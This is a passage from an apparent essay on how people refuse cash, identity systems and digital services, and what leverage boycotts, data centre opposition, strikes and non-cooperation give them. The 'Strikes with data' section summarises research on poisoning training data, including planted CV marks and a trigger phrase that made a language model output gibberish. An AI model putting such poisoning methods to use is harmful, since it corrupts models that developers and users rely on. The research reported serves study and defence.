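| 1 | 2% | – | 1.9% |

If each refusal cuts the cash share at the other shops by a quarter, two of the five shops stop taking cash. If it cuts the share by a third, all five stop. These figures are illustrative. In a real town, some customers turned away by the first shop would take their cash to the others, which could slow or stop the decline. But a woman who always paid in cash could become unable to do so because her neighbours changed their habits.

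### Sweden lets cash decline, then changes course

The share of Swedes who had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop fell from 40 percent in 2010 to 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. About one in three people who had wanted to pay cash in a shop had been refused. Swedish banknotes are legal tender, but contract law lets a shop and its customer agree on another way to pay. Arvidsson (2018), in *Transformation into a Cashless Sweden*, explains that a customer who walks past a sign saying the shop takes no cash counts as having agreed.

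Arvidsson calculated that merchants would have no incentive to accept cash once it fell below 7 percent of their sales, and expected this to happen in 2023. A survey of merchants suggested that half would have stopped taking cash by 2025. He thought this was probably an underestimate, partly because the survey did not account for how each refusal affects other shops and their customers.

Cash use fell steeply, but shops kept accepting cash for longer than he expected. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey, 67 percent of small businesses still accepted it, though they estimated that it made up only 7 percent of their customers' payments. The two surveys covered different businesses, so the comparison is rough. Businesses that accept cash said they do so mainly because customers ask for it, and many also want to serve particular customers or be ready for a crisis. Those that had stopped mainly cited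 the risk of robbery, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and the difficulty of depositing it. A calculation based only on profit margins leaves out many of these reasons.

In 2018 the Swedish government still left the future of cash largely to the market. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made Swedes more worried about a payment system that needs electricity and a network. The Riksbank now advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash at home for each adult. Since July 2026, food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash.

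Sweden is also preparing to keep cards working in a crisis, which does nothing for people who refuse to use them. Banks, shops and the Riksbank agreed in October 2025 to make card payments for food, medicine and fuel possible during network failures of up to seven days, according to the Swedish government's bill *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026). If this works, it will weaken the case for cash as an emergency reserve, but people will still depend on a card that their bank can cancel.

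### Nigeria's unwanted currency and missing banknotes

Nigerians could easily refuse the eNaira, a digital currency that their central bank launched for the public in October 2021. They already had cash, bank transfers and private payment apps, and the eNaira offered them little more. A 2023 working paper from the International Monetary Fund found that 98.5 percent of eNaira wallets went unused in any given week.

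Nigerians couldn't opt out of the central bank's next changes to cash. In October 2022 the bank announced that it would replace the three highest-value banknotes and cancel the old ones at the end of January 2023, a deadline it later moved to 10 February. It also limited cash withdrawals. Banks took in the old notes much faster than they gave out new ones, and the currency in circulation fell from about 3.3 trillion naira in October to about 1 trillion in February.

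People queued for hours at cash machines or paid street agents a large premium for notes. Market traders who accepted only cash lost customers, and crowds attacked bank branches in several cities. In March the supreme court ordered that the old notes remain valid until the end of the year.

The central bank had wanted to move people to digital payments. Many did switch, but mainly to bank transfers and private apps, which often failed under the load. More people opened eNaira wallets, but a year later the eNaira still made up less than 1 percent of the currency in circulation. A government can evidently make cash scarce within weeks, but it can't necessarily choose what people use instead. The shortage also made it harder to stay outside digital payments, because someone with no phone or bank account had fewer ways to buy food.

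### Food rations and fingerprints in India

India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a twelve-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. Enrolment has always been voluntary in principle, but a poor family that refuses may lose its subsidised grain. In many states, a member of the household must scan a finger at the ration shop, and the scan must match the national database. This check can fail because the shop has no signal or because years of manual work have worn the fingerprint away. A family excluded in this way loses food even though it never refused to enrol.

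Researchers disagree about how many people this affects. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested the checks in the state of Jharkhand in a large randomised experiment, published as a working paper in 2020. On average, requiring a fingerprint didn't reduce theft of grain or the amount families received. But families who hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, just under a quarter of the total, received about 10 percent less.

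Officials later used the electronic records to reduce the grain they sent to shops, assuming that shopkeepers still had stocks left over. Theft fell, but so did the rations people received. The economists estimated that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients in Jharkhand lost access at some point during the reforms.

The research firm IDinsight estimated in 2018 that problems with Aadhaar kept about 2 million people in three other states from getting their rations each month. It also found that other problems, such as shops with no grain, excluded more people than Aadhaar did. Much of the dispute is about which failures to blame on the identity system. In Jharkhand, for example, officials described cancelled ration cards as fakes, but researchers traced a sample and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households.

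The most bitter dispute is over the death of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl who died in Jharkhand in September 2017. Her family had lost its ration card because the card wasn't linked to Aadhaar. Her mother said Santoshi starved, while the government said she died of malaria.

In September 2018 India's supreme court allowed the state to require Aadhaar for subsidies but said that nobody should lose benefits because a fingerprint check failed. Ration shopkeepers are supposed to use another method when that happens, such as a paper register or a code sent to a phone. This helps a family only if it knows the rule and the shopkeeper follows it. Otherwise the family has to buy grain at the market price, which it may not be able to afford.

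### What the Amish buy and sell

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have refused much modern technology for over a century. They number more than 400,000 and are growing, and most children raised Amish join the church as adults. Each local congregation decides what its members may use. Many forbid electricity from the public grid, cars and television, but allow a shared telephone in a shed or a diesel engine in a workshop.

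They can do without a lot because they support one another. They run their own schools, rebuild a neighbour's barn after a fire and share large hospital bills. A single family that gave up insurance and the grid would have none of this support.

The Amish depend on trade with their neighbours. They sell milk, furniture, sheds and quilts, and many work in factories that make camper vans. They buy land, fuel, cloth and medical treatment, and pay income and property taxes. When dairies began to require refrigerated milk tanks, farmers who refused would have lost their buyers, so some congregations allowed tanks that ran on diesel engines and batteries.

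Their autonomy also depends on the law. The Amish object to social security because they believe the church should care for its own members. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay social security tax, and sold them to cover his debt. The publicity helped the Amish case, and in 1965 Congress exempted self-employed members of religious groups that had long provided for their own dependants. Anyone who takes the exemption gives up the benefits.

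Schooling caused another conflict. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen, and fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers five dollars each for keeping their children at home after the eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. The Court relied heavily on the long history of the Amish, and said that a personal philosophy like Henry David Thoreau's would not have been enough. Someone who rejects smartphones for philosophical reasons therefore can't expect the same protection.

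The Court set a limit in *United States v. Lee* (1982). Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, employed several other Amish people and had not paid social security tax for them. The justices ruled unanimously that he owed it. They reasoned that the 1965 exemption covered only the self-employed, and that people who go into business by choice must accept the rules that bind others. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers and their Amish employees, so this part of their independence rests on a law that Congress could repeal.

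A community that refuses a system may also make it harder for its own members to leave. An Amish teenager who stops school at fourteen has fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere, so leaving school early helps protect the community from outsiders but also gives it more leverage over her. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part in *Yoder*, objected that nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted.

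### Hills that the state could not reach

For much of history, people could escape a state by moving away. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott argued that many peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia and southern China descend from those who fled kingdoms in the valleys. The kingdoms wanted labour, taxes and soldiers, and their armies could not easily climb the mountains or stay there through the rains.

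Scott thought the fugitives also chose ways of life that made them hard to control. Rice in a flooded field ripens all at once, in plain sight, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Cassava grows underground and can be left there for up to two years, so a tax collector would have to dig it up root by root. People who lived in small groups and moved often were also hard to count or conscript.

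The historian Victor Lieberman argued that Scott overstated how far hill peoples shaped their lives around avoiding states, and gave too little weight to their own environment and politics. Scott himself described a lively trade in which highlanders exchanged forest products for salt and metal goods from the valleys. Like the Amish, the highlanders lived outside much of a state's control but were not self-sufficient.

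Scott warned readers not to apply his argument to the period since the Second World War. He thought "distance-demolishing technologies" such as railways, all-weather roads, telephones, helicopters and now information technology had given states the advantage. Governments also came to want the minerals and timber in the hills, and moved loyal settlers there. Living in the mountains gives little protection from a payment network or an identity database, because people encounter those systems when they buy medicine or enrol a child in school.

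### Duties to accept cash

The law can require some ordinary services to stay open to people who refuse newer ones. Sweden's *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026) requires food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash. Customers may use no more than 25 coins and may pay up to a tenth of an official price index figure, which is about 5,920 kronor according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sklepy zmuszone do przyjmowania płatności w gotówce. Europejski Bank Centralny ostrzega*. A shop may refuse all cash if it couldn't otherwise keep its staff safe or stay open, and may refuse a single payment for any "acceptable reason".

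The law changes little for now, since 97 percent of grocery businesses already took cash, according to the government's bill. In a motion to parliament, the opposition Social Democrats called the duty to take cash mainly a way to set a norm (Riksdag records). The government's legal reviewers, the Council on Legislation, advised against it.

Nobody supervises shops under the law or can fine them for breaking it, and one supermarket planned to keep refusing cash, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). The European Central Bank supported the law's aim but thought the exceptions too vague and the lack of supervision a weakness. The duty to accept cash could matter more if cash use keeps falling, since it may stop food shops from following other businesses in refusing cash. But a shop that then wants to stop taking cash will find it easy to claim an exception.

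A duty to accept cash also costs money. Suppose cash falls to 1 percent of sales in the imaginary shop, and the shop would lose a fifth of those sales by refusing it. Taking cash then brings in 600 euros of profit a year but costs 6,000 euros to handle, so the duty costs the shop 5,400 euros a year, or about half a percent of its sales. If a shop a tenth the size had the same handling costs, the duty would take more than 5 percent of its sales. The Swedish government expects no extra costs because nearly all the shops already take cash, but the few that would rather stop would still have to pay for handling it.

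Cash users also need somewhere to get banknotes. In Sweden the number of places to withdraw cash fell by about a fifth between 2020 and 2025. The Riksbank reports that ICA supermarkets make up just under 41 percent of those that remain, and they pay out only to customers of two banks. One company, Loomis, collects takings from shops on a commercial basis. Cash lets people pay without a bank's approval, but most still need a bank account to get it. Someone whose accounts have all been closed would need to get cash from an employer or a friend.

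On 8 March 2026, more than 73 percent of Swiss voters approved a government plan to protect the supply of cash in the constitution, while a campaign group's more far-reaching version received 45.6 percent (Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026)). *Cash In The Constitution* (von Wyl, 2026) reports that the government had told voters its plan would create no new tasks or costs and would not affect everyday life. The plan makes it harder for a later government to abolish cash, but doesn't require businesses to accept it.

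New York State has barred most shops from refusing cash since 21 March 2026 (Retail Insight Network, *New York requires retailers to accept cash payments*). The British government decided in August 2026 to let shops refuse cash and to concentrate on cash machines and places to deposit money (Dabo, 2026, *Can a store refuse cash?*). If Britain's shops follow Sweden's, people there may be able to withdraw banknotes that few businesses accept.

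In the euro area, cash fell from 68 percent of everyday payments in 2019 to 40 percent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *ECB pushes digital euro, exposing reliance on non-European payment systems* (2026). A draft EU regulation would require people to accept euro cash, but a December 2025 version (*Proposta di regolamento sul corso legale delle banconote e delle monete*) lets a buyer and seller agree on another means of payment. How much the rule helps cash users will depend on what counts as an agreement, since in Sweden a sign at the door counted as one.

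Cash also helps criminals, because it leaves no record. The Swedish police believe that people carry billions of kronor in cash out of the country each year, often to launder it. The Riksbank proposes to ban cash purchases above 10,000 kronor in shops. That limit would still let people buy food and medicine without a bank's permission, but make it harder to buy a car with the proceeds of crime.

### Public services without a login

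People can't choose another tax office the way they can choose another shop. Spain's administrative procedure law of 2015 lets most individuals decide whether to deal with public bodies electronically or on paper. Denmark sends official letters to a digital mailbox by default, and exempts people who can't use one, for example because they have a disability or no computer. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it helped those who had difficulty and offered another route to those who still couldn't apply.

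The Spanish rule protects people who choose not to use digital services as well as those who can't, because nobody has to prove they can't use a computer. The Danish and French rules cost less, but they don't help someone who objects to using the website even though they can. Even under the Spanish rule, a person may have to book their appointment online.

Like shops that handle cash, public offices cost more per visit when fewer people use them. A counter that costs 100,000 euros a year costs 10 euros per visit if it receives 10,000 visits. If it receives only 1,000, each visit costs 100 euros, and a council short of money will want to close it. Several agencies can share one counter, as they do in France's *France services* offices, or staff can visit villages on certain days. Sweden's government decided against a general duty for public bodies to accept cash because it thought the need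 varied too much between services. Parliament then asked the government to investigate whether some public bodies should have to accept it, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

A paper form lets people deal with the state without a phone, a login or the company that runs the login. People who use one are still in the state's records, because a clerk types their answers into the same database.

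## What can people who refuse these systems withhold?

A woman who pays in cash and files her taxes on paper depends less on her bank and on the company that runs the online tax login, but they may not notice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening service by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. He used this distinction to explain why Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing customers did it little harm. The first to leave were often the people who would have complained most, so the managers heard fewer complaints.

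Leaving therefore gives people leverage only if the supplier needs what they take with them. In Emerson's theory, the weaker side can improve its position in four ways. It can reduce its own dependence by wanting less of what the stronger side supplies or by finding it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger side more dependent by forming a coalition, so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to, or by getting the stronger side to value what the weaker side provides more.

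### Wanting less: boycotts

Customers who can do without a product can withhold their spending. Suppose an AI company has 50 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and it spends half of that on the computing they use. Some demand a change that would cost the company $300 million a year. Each subscriber who leaves reduces its profit by $120 a year, so 2.5 million people, or 5 percent, would have to stay away for a year for the lost profit to match the cost of the change. If they came back after three months, it would take 10 million. People who use a free version have less to withhold. Their departure could save the company money, although it would lose their data and the chance to sell them something later.

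Boycotts of this size do happen. In April 2023, conservative Americans began boycotting Bud Light beer after it ran a promotion with a transgender influencer. The marketing researchers Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that sales over the next three months were about 28 percent lower than in the same months of earlier years. Drinkers gave up very little, because similar beers were on the same shelf. The researchers had also studied a 2020 boycott of the food company Goya, whose chief executive had praised President Trump. Goya's sales rose by 22 percent because Trump's supporters bought more, but the increase disappeared within three weeks.

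A supplier with many small customers is harder to hurt. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech there. Facebook made some concessions, but its revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, because millions of other advertisers kept buying.

### Finding alternatives: the Montgomery car pool

Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers when they began to boycott its segregated buses in December 1955. They still had to get to work, so they organised a car pool with several hundred vehicles, which let them keep the boycott going for 381 days.

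The bus company needed the boycotters' fares. In April 1956 it told its drivers to stop enforcing segregated seating, but the city went to court to make it continue. The city also tried to stop the car pool that boycotters used instead of the buses, and a judge banned it that November. On the same day, the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling that segregation on Alabama's buses was unconstitutional. The boycott had made the company give way, but the city did not depend on bus fares and gave way only when a court forced it to.

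Users of digital services can also strengthen a competitor by giving it their data. Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht simulated this in 2021. In some cases, when 20 percent of a large company's users gave their data to a small competitor, the competitor got 80 percent of the way to the large company's best performance. Nobody has yet organised a transfer on that scale.

### Coalitions over land, water and electricity

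A data centre needs a site, a grid connection and usually water for cooling. Local councils, utilities and state regulators control these, so a few officials can block a project before a company has built anything. In February 2026 more than 300 people attended a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, about a planned data centre. The council voted unanimously to rule out data centres on the site, less than two weeks after the project became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Two months later a public water utility near Detroit halted new water and sewer services to data centres for a year. Naked Capitalism's *How Local Communities Are Challenging Big Tech Data Centers’ Noise, Pollution* (2026) reports that this blocked a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

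Several organisations track such refusals across the United States. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancelled projects. So does the tracker Relae, whose results McLaren summarises in *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

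| Tracker | Months of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, via McLaren | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

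The totals are rough, because the two trackers that cover the summer differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. It expects the largest American technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI this year. But spending on the cancelled plans would have been spread over several years, and a company may build the same data centre somewhere else, so the figures don't show how much computing capacity the opposition has prevented.

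The simplest way for a data centre developer to get around a town's refusal is to build elsewhere. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. If a developer could try five towns, and each independently had an even chance of stopping the project, all five would stop it only about 3 percent of the time. A statewide rule removes many sites at once. New York introduced the first such rule in July, pausing state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

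Local limits on data centres are also spreading. On 3 November, voters in ten states backed new limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Many apply only to large projects or last only a few months, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. According to the article, existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition. Local refusals could therefore make people more dependent on the companies that already own the most computing capacity.

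### The Texas pause

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid and paused approvals in the meantime. The requests totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is almost seven times the capacity under construction nationwide, so developers were unlikely to build most of it anyway. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

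Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep the pause until lawmakers passed new rules. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information on how data centres affect nearby communities. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, though the operator was not due to report its findings until 10 December (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre (Fox 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Other developers are hurrying to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office in January.

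While Abbott was campaigning, opponents of data centres could threaten to withhold their votes. After he lost, they had nothing left to withhold from him, but he still controlled the permits for another two months.

Developers can also avoid the grid, and some in Texas are building their own gas-fired power plants (Tom's Hardware, *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*). AI companies have begun to sue over local refusals (TechRadar, *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*). ABI Research expects the 70 gigawatts under construction to go ahead mostly as planned (*2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction*, 2026). It forecasts that large new training centres will move to federal land, to remote sites with their own power, and to Nordic and Gulf countries.

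Communities have mostly used this leverage to protect themselves from higher electricity bills, noise and water shortages. In July, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Few towns have asked a company to change what it does with AI. A council could make such a demand only if the company had no equally good site elsewhere and the law let the council consider more than local effects. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support the local debates but worry that the focus on buildings obscures the wider power of AI companies.

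### Strikes with data

People who use an online service supply it with data. In a *data strike*, they keep using the service but withhold or delete the data its models learn from. In 2019 Vincent, Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against a system that recommends films. MIT Technology Review later reported that in one experiment, a strike by 30 percent of users halved the system's accuracy. Organising that many people would be difficult, and the company would still have everyone else's ratings.

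A smaller group may achieve more by changing its data together. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied a group of freelancers who all insert the same unusual mark into their CVs. They want the platform's model to learn to link that mark with a particular skill. In the simplest case, the chance that the model gives a marked CV the label they want is at least

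1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

where α is the group's share of all CVs and ξ is the share of other people's CVs that contain the mark by chance. If half a percent of freelancers take part and the mark otherwise appears in one CV in 100,000, the plan works at least 99.8 percent of the time. If the mark appears in one CV in 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 80 percent, and at one in 100 it disappears. The researchers trained a language model more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of real CVs, and the results closely matched the theory.

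Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner applied the idea to music in 2024. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 percent of the training data placed a song at carefully chosen points in their playlists. The recommendation system then suggested it up to 40 times as often as other songs that appeared equally often in the data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model.

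These are all early experimental results, and the companies involved did not fight back. A platform that discovers the mark can delete it. A group that wants to bargain must be able to end the disruption once the company agrees, but people who have planted corrupted documents across the web may not be able to remove them. Fraudsters can use the same technique, so companies have good reason to defend against it whatever the group's cause.

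Users who strike also can't take back what a company has already copied. In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, deleted or defaced their answers because the site had agreed to supply data to OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended the users. A year earlier, volunteers had closed thousands of Reddit's discussion forums to protest against new charges for outside apps. Reddit kept the charges and threatened to replace the volunteers. It later licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year.

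Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is generated by other models. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get steadily worse if each generation learns only from the output of the previous one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Old human data therefore remains useful even if people stop supplying more. But it doesn't include later news or scientific results, so people who produce new information have more to withhold than people whose past posts are already archived.

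### Getting paid for new information

Even people who produce new information have little bargaining power on their own. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. If one newspaper refuses to license an article, a developer can get the same facts from another. They propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain through organisations that represent many of them, which could negotiate payment and limits on what the AI may do with the information.

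Independent sellers who agree on a price may break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to declare this kind of bargaining legal. They doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have so much political influence. That influence could also stop governments from making the exception. Their paper argues for the proposal but doesn't test it, and the proposal would also depend on stopping developers from copying the information without permission.

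Copyright law can strengthen authors' bargaining position. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over nearly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training on books was legal if the company had bought them. Under that ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a book and train on it even if the author refuses.

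Hollywood's writers had a union that controlled much more of the supply. About 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days from 2 May 2023. Studios could get by for a while with finished scripts, reality shows and foreign series, but AI could not yet write a film they wanted to make. The actors' union joined the strike in July, which shut down most of the remaining production.

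The contract that ended the writers' strike bars studios from treating AI as a writer or using its text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on the writers' scripts, and it does not bind companies that never signed it.

Video game performers went on strike from July 2024 to June 2025 and won the right to withdraw their consent, during a strike, for a company to generate new material from their digital copies. Without this right, the company could have used the performers' own voices to get through a walkout. Workers elsewhere could demand similar terms while their strikes still hurt employers.

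### Withdrawing consent

Emerson noticed that a group can gain influence over a powerful member by giving that person status that it can later take away. Rulers similarly want people to accept their authority. Protesters threaten to withdraw that acceptance, and with it the everyday cooperation that lets a government function.

Nonviolent resistance has become less effective. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Erica Chenoweth reports that from the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 percent of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or gain independence succeeded. The rate reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent have succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent campaigns.

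Campaigns have also become smaller. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation, which put more pressure on a government. Organising online also exposes movements to surveillance. Part of the decline may come from social media making protests easier to start, which would add many weak campaigns to the count.

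Chenoweth also observed that almost every campaign in which at least 3.5 percent of the population actively participated had succeeded. One exception is the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011, which failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part. The monarchy had oil income, recruited many of its police and soldiers abroad, and received troops from Saudi Arabia, so it needed the protesters' consent less than most governments would have. The foreign recruits also had fewer ties to the protesters that might have led them to refuse orders.

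### Three groups compared

What a group can withhold depends on who else could supply it and whether the stronger side could take it. The table compares three cases: a small community that provides for itself, as the Amish partly do; a large minority in a city; and a poor country with valuable minerals.

| Group | What it holds | Can the stronger side replace it? | Can the stronger side take it by force? |
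|---|---|---|---|
| Small self-sufficient community | Its land, and a few goods it sells | Easily, from other farms and workshops | The land, yes |
| Large urban minority | Work, spending, votes and presence in the streets | Slowly, if many of its members do essential jobs | It can clear the streets and cancel votes, but it can't easily force people to work well or to shop |
| Mineral-rich poor country | Ore, and permission to export it | Partly, over years, with new mines or other materials | Yes, if it can hold the mines and the roads |

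The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which goes into many batteries. In February 2025 it halted cobalt exports to raise the price, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled. But nearly half of the batteries in new electric cars already contain no cobalt, and high prices encourage manufacturers to use less. Congo has also lost control of the mines at Rubaya, which produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics. The M23 rebels, whom Rwanda supports, captured them in 2024. The government holds the export permits, so ordinary Congolese may gain little from their country's leverage.

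The urban minority is the only one of the three groups whose main asset is its willing cooperation. An army can guard a mine more easily than it can make thousands of nurses and drivers do their jobs carefully. But the minority would lose the most if AI took over those jobs.

### When nobody needs the people who refuse

In Emerson's terms, a pessimist could argue that a group has no leverage over a government or company that loses nothing when the group withdraws, however little the group depends on others. The stronger side can ignore the group, or remove it if it holds something valuable. In the 1830s the state of Georgia and white settlers wanted the Cherokees' land and had little use for their labour or trade. The Cherokees had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The US government expelled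 about 16,000 of them anyway, and perhaps 4,000 died. On this view, automation could put far more people in the same position.

People who refuse these systems can have leverage because removing or watching them takes money and staff. A government that only wants quiet may find it cheaper to make concessions. AI systems also run at physical sites that need land, electricity, water and repairs, which people nearby can refuse to provide. The people who run the systems may also sympathise with those outside. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their opposition led Google to let the contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

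This reply is convincing for societies as they are today, but some parts of it would weaken sooner than others. Cheap surveillance makes control less expensive, and companies that automate their own work will have fewer employees who might object. The need for land and electricity is likely to last longest, since no model runs without power. But a company can choose where to build, and therefore whose consent it needs. For example, it could avoid a Virginia county where residents can vote out the officials who approve a data centre, and build in a Gulf monarchy where they can't.
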